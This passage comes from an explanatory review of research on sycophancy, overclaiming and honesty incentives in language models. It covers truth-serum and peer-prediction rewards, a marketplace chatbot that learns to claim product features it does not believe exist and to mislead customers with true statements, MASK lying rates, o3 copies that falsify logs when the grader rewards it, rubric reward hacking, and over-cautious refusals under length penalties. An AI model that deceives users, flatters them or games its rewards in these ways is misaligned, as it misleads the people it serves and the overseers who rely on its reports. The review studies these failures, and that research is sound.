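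He interprets the gap between 4.2 and 3.7 as lasting damage from sycophancy. This seems unlikely, because the original model, which had no such training, ended up with a larger error than either. The models' ranking also depends on how many questions he used to fit the formula. With 50, the model trained to agree did better than the one trained on correct answers (7.7 against 10.8).

Even a successful recalibration might not remove the effect of sycophancy, because the distortion depends on what the user thinks. Suppose a model reports 20 points above its belief when the user thinks a claim is true, and 20 points below when the user thinks it is false. A report of 0.50 can come from a belief of 0.30 or 0.70. If the two cases are equally common and the beliefs are accurate, half of these claims will be true. The reports of 0.50 will look calibrated even though each is off by 20 points, and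 a formula that uses only the reported probability will leave them unchanged. An evaluator who knows each user's opinion can separate the two cases, or can ask the question again without the opinion.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Like thumbs-up ratings, another family of methods needs no answer key. These methods score each answer by how it relates to answers from other people or models. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted score highest.

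Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and we ask a model ten times whether this is right. Seven answers are "no" and three are "yes". Each also predicts that 60 per cent of the group will say "no". The score has two parts:

1. The *information score* is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The average is geometric, but this makes no difference when all the predictions are the same.)
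2. The *prediction score* is a log score for the prediction, shifted so that a perfect prediction earns zero. Here it is 0.7 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.4/0.3), or about −0.02.

| | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 70% | 30% |
| Predicted share | 60% | 40% |
| Information score | ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 | ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.13 | −0.31 |

Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They reward honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses the example of people who exaggerate their tax deductions. Someone who does this might guess that 60 per cent of people do it too, and expect honest taxpayers to guess only 30 per cent. They therefore expect the average guess to be below 60 per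 cent, so "yes" seems likely to be surprisingly common. An honest taxpayer reasons the same way about "no".

Weaver and Prelec tested the method with questionnaires that asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so claiming to know them revealed exaggeration or carelessness. In the first study, with 133 people, the top third by truth serum score won $25 each. Some participants also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In a second study, with 117 people, the researchers raised this bonus to 25 cents and paid participants, in dollars, 1.5 times their information score on each item.

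| Invented items claimed | No special payment | Bonus per item only | Truth serum only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (10 cents) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second study (25 cents) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. In a third study, people who received the payments with no explanation of how they worked also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is encouraging for training a model, which also has to learn from unexplained rewards.

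### The truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model, SmolLM3-3B, read a user's opinion and then wrote 64 answers to each true-or-false question. With each answer, it also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The 64 answers served as the group of respondents, so training needed no answer key or human ratings.

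The main measure was the share of 100 test questions on which the model's answer changed when the user's opinion was added. This comes close to measuring inflation directly, since the answer without the opinion is an estimate of what the model believes. Training lowered the share from 23 to 4 per cent. Accuracy with the user's opinion present rose from 80 to 93 per cent, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points. Rewarding correct answers instead, which requires an answer key, brought the share to 5 per cent.

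The result is less certain than these figures suggest. The same procedure did not reduce sycophancy on this test in Llama, Qwen or Gemma models of similar size. It reduced sycophancy in a fifth model, Phi-3, but only at a checkpoint that the researchers hand-picked using the correct answers. They did this because later in training the model gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. When the user objected repeatedly, all five models held their position for longer, and the increase was statistically significant in three. Each experiment used only one training run per model.

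It is also unclear why the method sometimes works. Rewarding the model only for its predictions, not its answers, still cut the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their theory cannot explain this. They raise the possibility that telling the model in the prompt that it would be rewarded for surprisingly common answers discouraged it from agreeing, regardless of the actual reward. Rewarding only the answers led the model to give the same answer to every question.

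Where an answer key exists, developers can instead train the model on example answers that ignore the user's opinion. This brought the share down to 1 per cent and used about an eightieth of the computing power.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, averaged over questions, a sycophantic answer earns less than an honest one in a large enough group, though it can earn more on a particular question. In one of their examples, 90 per cent of a model's honest answers would match the user's opinion, but the predicted share is only 50 per cent. Always agreeing then earns ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, while answering honestly earns 0.37 on average. This matters little, because the model already tends to share the user's opinion. The method has a more basic limit, which is that it rewards a model for stating what it believes, so a false belief would survive the training.

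### Predicting another model's answer

The truth serum works most easily when there are only a few possible answers. *Peer prediction*, the wider family to which it belongs, can also score long written answers. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) developed in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, one model is the source, another is the target, and a third, called the expert, predicts what the target wrote. The source earns

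ln(probability of the target's answer after reading the source's answer) − ln(probability before).

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2. If reading the source's answer raises this to 0.5, the source scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.1, the source scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. Every model serves as both source and target, and its final score is an average. The idea is that the true answer to a question helps predict other answers to it, including mistaken ones.

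Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

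A weak expert can be an advantage because it relies on the source more than an expert that can solve the problem alone. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to the weak expert's predictions, and the source is penalized more. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

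The method can also fail when too many models deceive. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. This is a serious concern for sycophancy because copies of one model share the same training and will tend to flatter the same user in the same way.

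### When approval still pays

Both methods have proofs that honesty is the reporter's best strategy, but the proofs assume that the score is the reporter's only reward. A reward for approval breaks that assumption. In the Sydney example, "no" scored 0.13 and "yes" scored −0.31. If a thumbs-up reward adds 0.5 to every answer that agrees with the user, "yes" scores 0.19, more than "no". Training that compares answers within the group will then make "yes" more common.

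The truth serum can even make this worse for a while. Suppose eight of the ten answers have become "yes", but the predicted share is still 40 per cent. "Yes" is now surprisingly common, so its information score is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, and the score for "no" is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. Until the predictions catch up, the truth serum and the thumbs-up reward both favour agreement. Weaver and Prelec found something similar among people in their first study, when they calculated scores for the group that had received only the 10-cent bonus. Claiming to know an invented item would have earned that group 0.23 on average, and admitting ignorance 0.08. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise temporarily while their model learned to predict, and saw such a rise in four of their five experiments with truth serum rewards.

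The truth serum still worked despite the bonuses in Weaver and Prelec's studies, partly because the researchers knew how large the bonuses were and deliberately made honesty pay more. In the second study, people who received both payments earned an average of 35 cents per item. Claiming to recognise everything would have earned them 8 cents, a bonus of 25 minus a truth serum penalty of 17. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that claiming everything would have paid more if the bonus had been above about 72 cents, assuming nobody else changed their answers.

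A better scoring formula is unlikely to remove the problem. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes studied advisers who care about the decision their forecasts influence, such as a climate scientist with ties to a company that builds flood barriers. They prove that no payment scheme with a limited budget can always produce the decision that honest forecasts would. The worst-case error has a minimum that grows in proportion to the advisers' outside interest and halves when the budget doubles. Their evaluator eventually learns whether the flood happened, which makes the task easier than scoring answers that nobody can check. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction method, which scores people's answers against each other, that handled outside rewards.

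Neither Mytsyk's team nor Qiu's included a reward for approval in the training meant to restore honesty. Their results show that the scores they used can undo learned dishonesty once the reward that caused it is removed. A company that wants to keep its thumbs-up reward would have to make the truth serum score large enough to outweigh it. In the Sydney example, the company would need to know whether the reward for agreeing with the user is more or less than 0.44, which would vary from one question to the next.

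## A shopping assistant trained on customer satisfaction

A customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three microwave ovens have a quick-start button. The chatbot's instructions list the button for two ovens and leave it unspecified for the third, which is the cheapest. Before training on customer satisfaction, the chatbot replies that two ovens have the button and the third's listing is unclear. After that training, it replies that all three have the button and recommends the cheapest.

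*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated marketplace that the same team built for *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario offers three products of the same kind, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can read the features, but the customer sees at most the prices. She states one requirement, talks to the chatbot, and buys one product or none.

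Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 comparisons, each between two conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose the more satisfying conversation without knowing whether the product met the requirement. This reward resembles the thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update, but here it was the only reward.

### What the chatbot claimed

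To measure how much the facts affected the claims, the team made three versions of each of 1,200 test scenarios. They changed only the chatbot's information about the cheapest product. Its instructions listed the required feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it unspecified. The temptation to exaggerate was strongest for the cheapest product, because a cheap product with the right feature would please the customer most. A language model then classified each reply as claiming that the feature was present, absent or uncertain. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

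| Feature in the instructions | Claimed present, before training | Claimed present, after | Claimed absent, before | Claimed absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly. Its rate of unfounded claims that the feature was present rose from 22.3 to 79.1 per cent when its presence was unknown, and from 18.8 to 70.9 per cent when it was absent.

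Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. It is 1 if the facts completely determine the claims, and 0 if each claim is equally common whatever the facts are. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 16 when the feature was absent, a slightly smaller effect than the 21 when the feature was unknown.

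The table also shows how far a customer should trust each kind of claim. In this test the three conditions were equally common. Before training, the instructions supported 73 per cent of the chatbot's claims that a feature was present. After training they supported 39 per cent, hardly more than the 33 per cent that a chatbot would achieve by claiming every feature. Claims that a feature was absent remained reliable, with the instructions supporting 75 per cent of them before training and 79 per cent after it. A customer who knows that the reward favours claims that a feature is present can therefore still trust the chatbot when it says a feature is absent.

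### Whether the chatbot still knew the truth

A chatbot might claim that a product has a feature it lacks because the chatbot has misread its instructions. To separate the model's beliefs from its claims, Liang and colleagues asked it whether the product had the feature, with 1 for yes and 2 for no, and used the token probabilities of the answer to estimate its belief. After training, the model claimed that products had the feature much more often than before, especially when its estimated belief that they did was low. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

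This is good evidence that the model's claims differed from its beliefs, but weaker evidence that the beliefs stayed accurate, because the comparison groups answers by what the model believed rather than by the facts. A model that misread its instructions more often after training, and also claimed almost every feature, would produce a similar pattern. Other results suggest that training caused some confusion. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting invented content, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent for answers to questions and from 58 to 51 per cent for summaries. The test involves no customer to please, although a habit of approving things could carry over to it.

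The belief question also had no option for uncertainty, while the classification of claims did. When the instructions left a feature unspecified, neither answer to the belief question was right, so the estimate may partly reflect the model's preference for one of the two digits. The conclusion is safer for absent features, because the instructions contained the correct answer. The team warns that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

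Both models were small and already dated in 2025. Smolin and Wilder found that a single question measures belief poorly in weak models. Wording also affected the weak models' decisions, and they often needed a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. Wording alone cannot explain the marketplace results, since the questions were the same before and after training, but it does make the size of the gap uncertain.

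A better test would let the trained chatbot buy products for itself, with a gain if a product has the feature and a loss if it does not. Researchers could then check whether it avoids products that it recommends to customers.

### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit in 1986 as speech produced with indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but a bullshitter does not care either way. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a number. Let *p* be the model's belief that a statement is true, and *y* its claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The *Bullshit Index* is

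BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, and *q* is the share of statements claimed to be true. The result, *r*, is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index of 1 means claims are unrelated to beliefs. An index near 0 means claims either match beliefs closely or consistently reverse them, and the sign of *r* shows which.

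Suppose a chatbot sells four products, and its beliefs that each has a certain feature are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The standard deviation of these beliefs is 0.316. If the chatbot claims the feature for only the first two products, *r* is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.316 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the index is 0.05. The table gives the index for other patterns of claims, along with a simpler measure, the average claim minus the average belief.

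| Claims, in order of belief | *r* | Index | Average claim minus average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.73 | 0.27 | +0.25 |
| Yes, no, no, no | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined | +0.50 |

In the marketplace, training raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent interval 0.216 to 0.355). That is a large change, but the index alone does not show whether the assistant claimed too many features or too few. In the example, claiming one too many and claiming one too few both give 0.27. Claiming every feature, the most extreme inflation, leaves the index undefined because a correlation requires the claims to vary.

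A correlation can also miss inflation completely. If a chatbot stated probabilities and always added 20 points to its belief, the correlation would be 1 and the index 0. Yes-or-no claims can have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot gives every feature either a 40 or a 5 per cent chance, and claims every feature it puts at 40 per cent. The index is again 0, although the chatbot probably expects most of its positive claims to be false. The average gap between claim and belief would reveal the inflation in both cases, so an evaluator should report it alongside the index.

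The index is also misleading when beliefs hardly vary. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a wider set of advice and sales scenarios, and interpret them as signs of substantial indifference to truth. They used only scenarios in which the instructions stated a drawback, and checked whether the model disclosed it. A model that read its instructions correctly would be nearly certain of every drawback, so its beliefs would vary too little to correlate with anything. The correlations reported with these values, −0.48 and −0.13, also do not fit the formula, but would if they were ten times smaller.

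### Comparing beliefs and claims in newer models

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared what 30 widely used models believed with what they claimed in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the fact had a yes-or-no answer. If the model's answers were inconsistent, they recorded that it had no belief, an option the marketplace test lacked. They then gave the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement, and counted the model as lying if its claim contradicted its belief.

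The share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to lie more often (rank correlation with honesty −0.60). Small size therefore does not explain why a model's claims can differ from its beliefs.

These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, people wrote the prompts adversarially, testing them against a list of models from 2024. In most categories, between 15 and 25 per cent of the prompts directly asked the model to contradict its belief, and about half of those on disinformation did. The pressure also came from the visible prompt, not from an unseen reward in training.

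Researchers have since used the benchmark to test corrections for dishonesty and build larger collections of lies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B answered honestly in 53.6 per cent of cases. Changing its internal activations in a direction associated with honesty raised this to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the method. Anthropic included MASK scenarios in a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The collection's labels reflect only whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts its neutral one, not what the model intended.

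Two other studies estimate beliefs in ways that could improve on the marketplace's single question. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about where it is on a grid, whether it has a key, and whether a door is open, then compares these beliefs with the agent's actions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tells models to give false answers, then asks separately how defensible each answer is and how likely it is to be true. An evaluator could use the two scores to check whether a model that sounds confident is also confident that its answer is true.

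Researchers can test whether a reward is the cause by changing what a model believes about its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did this with two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3 line, one saved early in training and one saved late. Some versions of each copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and others learned the opposite. The late copy's willingness to break an explicit promise or falsify a log depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded, while the early copy's depended on it only slightly. This is more direct evidence of a reward's influence than a gap between what a model believes and what it claims, which could have other causes.

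#### True statements that mislead

Comparing a chatbot's claims with its beliefs does not detect *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. In one marketplace scenario, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The listing for the cheapest model doesn't give a filter type, while another model is listed with a HEPA filter. The trained chatbot replies that the cheapest one "may meet your requirement" and praises its price and bagless design. It doesn't mention that this model isn't known to have the filter, though another is. The reply can mislead the customer without contradicting the chatbot's beliefs.

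Such replies left customers worse off. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1 to 1. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Other things being equal, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. The figure for unverified claims after training was 0.53. However, a language model decided which replies were paltering, and people asked to make the same judgement often disagreed with each other.

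An evaluator can catch misleading omissions by measuring what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried this in several kinds of conversation, including one where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. After each of the seller's statements, a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house, and the researchers measured how far these were from the truth. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than a count of false statements did. Models trained with RLHF were deceptive in 43 per cent of turns on average. Training with a reward that penalised deception reduced it by 77.6 per cent relative to other instruction-tuned models.

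### Feedback after the customer knows the outcome

The marketplace team's own correction is to delay the customer's feedback. In *hindsight simulation*, the simulated customer buys a product, learns whether it meets her requirement, and only then judges the conversation. If she judged it immediately, her satisfaction would depend on what she expects from the product, and the chatbot could raise her expectations with a false claim. Once she knows the outcome, a false claim that led to a bad purchase lowers her satisfaction.

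The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1, and utility is the purchase score described above.

| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| In hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| In hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though their purchases were on average worse than buying nothing. With hindsight, the average purchase scored above zero but well below the maximum of 1.

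Liang and colleagues also tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, using versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person took part in one of ten scenarios. Half saw replies from one chatbot, and the other half saw replies from the other.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
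| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a shop that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. Because there were only ten scenarios, the exact figures depend on which products were included, but the difference in regret is large.

Feedback in hindsight rewards good purchases, which can differ from rewarding honest reports. Suppose the chatbot believes that the cheapest product has the feature with probability *p*, and the customer will buy it only if the chatbot claims outright that it does. The purchase scores 1 if the feature is there and −1 if it is not, so its average score is 2*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. A chatbot trained on this score does best by claiming the feature outright whether *p* is 60 or 99 per cent. The trainer would have to add a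 proper scoring rule to get the chatbot to report 60 per cent when that is what it believes.

Hindsight may also make a chatbot too cautious. In the study with people, participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products. If training works the same way, a customer whom the chatbot discourages from buying a suitable product may never discover the mistake and complain.

The method also requires predicting outcomes, since trainers cannot wait years to learn whether medical or financial advice was good. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B simulated the outcomes. When the much weaker Llama 2 7B simulated them instead, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But predicting the course of an illness is far harder than finding out whether a television has the right screen, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate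 simulations.

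## Bonuses and penalties for length

Suppose a model can add claims to its answer to a history question. Each claim earns 1 point if it is true and loses 1 if it is false. A claim to which the model assigns probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it is worth making whenever *p* is above 0.5. If every claim also earns a bonus of 0.2, true or false, the average becomes 2*p* − 0.8 and the threshold falls to 0.4. A penalty of 0.2 per claim instead raises the threshold to 0.6.

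The table shows the effect on a model with 100 possible claims and accurate beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's beliefs are the same in all three cases.

| Length term per claim | Bar | True claims made | False claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 0.4 | 42 | 18 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 0.6 | 32 | 8 |

The bonus adds ten claims, all of which the model considers more likely false than true. The overall share of false claims rises only from 25 to 30 per cent, so a reader may not notice. An evaluator could find the model's threshold for making a claim by asking it separately how likely each of its claims is to be true and taking the lowest answer.

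A developer who knows the bonus can offset it with a larger penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training in which a right answer earns a reward, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer incurs a fixed penalty. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is λ, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A bonus of *b* for answering lowers this threshold to (λ − *b*)/(1 + λ). With a bonus of 0.2, raising the penalty from 1 to 1.4 restores the threshold to 0.5.

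A penalty on length also encourages the model to drop caveats such as "I'm not certain, but", because they add words without increasing the reward for accuracy. The model may then make fewer false claims but sound equally sure of claims to which it assigns probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95. Numerical confidence should be safer, since "80 per cent" and "60 per cent" are the same length and a length term doesn't directly favour either.

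### Longer answers and more false claims

Much of the apparent success of early RLHF came from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of general questions, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To control for length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 per cent on a set of conversations and 53 per cent on technical questions.

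They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. On conversations, the length-only model won 64 per cent and ordinary RLHF won 63 per cent. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer answers, but the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT. The win rates do not measure whether the longer answers contained more false claims.

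More recent work has also examined accuracy, in training that uses *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share that a grading model marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 8.6 per cent depended on claims being correct or on leaving something out. Such a rubric works much like a bonus for each claim with a weak penalty for errors. In the opening example, a bonus of 1 or more would make every claim worth making.

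Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Using a more accurate grader instead of a weak one roughly halved the loss of overall quality. The evidence about the cause is correlational, because the researchers did not change the weights to see whether the errors went away.

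In *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026), Wu, Xiao and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents. Rubric training raised the model's accuracy from 22.8 to 24.6 per cent and its median answer length from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. It also raised the failure rate on rubrics against hallucination (invented content) by about 2 per cent. That increase is modest for answers 72 per cent longer, but an answer either passes or fails each rubric, so the failure rate does not measure how many false claims an answer contains.

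Wu and colleagues also tried penalising long reasoning. The median answer fell to 1,754 tokens, and accuracy fell to 20.9 per cent, lower than before rubric training. They do not report the effect on hallucination.

Leaving out the length term can make answers longer or shorter. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without a length penalty. But in *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, removing the length term made descriptions shorter than the original model's, possibly because saying less avoids mistakes. Setting a minimum length largely fixed this.

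### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested what happens to other biases when a developer corrects only for length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model of the kind that favours answers that sound certain, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each answer's reward. At the heaviest setting, a ten-token caveat lowered the reward by 0.8 points. They trained four models at each setting. Each model then gave a best guess and a probability for 1,000 trivia questions, and answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

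| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26 points | 25 points | 30 points | 41 points |
| Right answer given more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

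With the penalty, the gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. Training without the penalty hardly changed either measure, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the wider gap. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for accuracy at the heaviest penalty runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

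Lamparth and colleagues argue that training pushes the model towards certainty because hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and because the reward model already grades unhedged answers higher. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model gave the trained models' answers higher grades for stating more confidence. They also did not measure refusals, which could lower accuracy too. They used only one starting model and one reward model. They had no separate estimate of what the model believed, so the higher confidence could reflect either inflated reports or false beliefs.

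A length penalty may affect other biases differently. It did not significantly change how often the models abandoned an answer when a user objected. But Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour flattery in that setting. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a length penalty still gamed the reward, but through over-cautious refusals.

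#### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a reward that adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Training shifts each feature by the sum of its correlations with these three, divided by the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The correlations are measured across the starting model's own answers.

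Suppose the drift weight is 1 and the starting model's longer answers are less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and somewhat better (0.3), while confidence and quality are unrelated. With length in the reward, training raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations and quality by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. With length removed, both rise by 1, so the correction increases confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.3. If longer answers were worse (−0.3), the same correction would improve quality by 0.3. The benchmark result would be the same in both cases, because it does not depend on which answers the starting model tends to write.

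Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to rule out substitution, and none measured confidence in the trained model. They recommend that developers:

- use the corrected reward to train a model or select among its answers, then measure the quality of the results;
- measure other biases in those results, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
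- report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the correction, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty; and
- repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models.

If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length carried useful information about quality. A model that passes all these tests could still have learned a bias that nobody measured.

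### Other corrections for length

A developer can estimate how reward rises with length and subtract that trend. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits one curve to answers from many prompts. They applied it to five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent with one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.

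Removing a length direction from the reward model's activations, as Fein and colleagues do for hedging, worked better. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on the general requests, and four of them chose better answers. Neither test measured stated confidence or the number of false claims.

Another approach is to balance the preference data so that, for any difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to chance. Balancing worked better on technical questions, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57 per cent of the time. On conversations, the correlation barely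 changed. These tests measured preferences, so the effects on confidence and false claims are unknown. In principle, comparing answers of equal length prevents a caveat from being penalized for its length, though it still takes space that another claim could fill.

The third option is to apply the length term only to correct answers. In the formula from *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns nothing. In the opening example, applying the term only to true claims roughly halves the distortion: a bonus of 0.2 lowers the bar to 1/2.2, or 0.45, instead of 0.40, and a penalty of the same size raises it to 0.56 instead of 0.60.

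When the length penalty applies only to correct answers, a caveat is penalized less, on average, if the model is less sure. The caveat reduces the expected reward by γ times its length times the probability that the answer is right, so the reduction at a belief of 0.3 is a third of the reduction at 0.9. But the formula never rewards a caveat, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected reward.

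A reward for brevity can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, gave the largest length reward to the shortest correct answer and also trained on reasoning they had cut short. On olympiad problems, a small model's accuracy rose by 4.6 per cent while its output shrank by 46.3 per cent.

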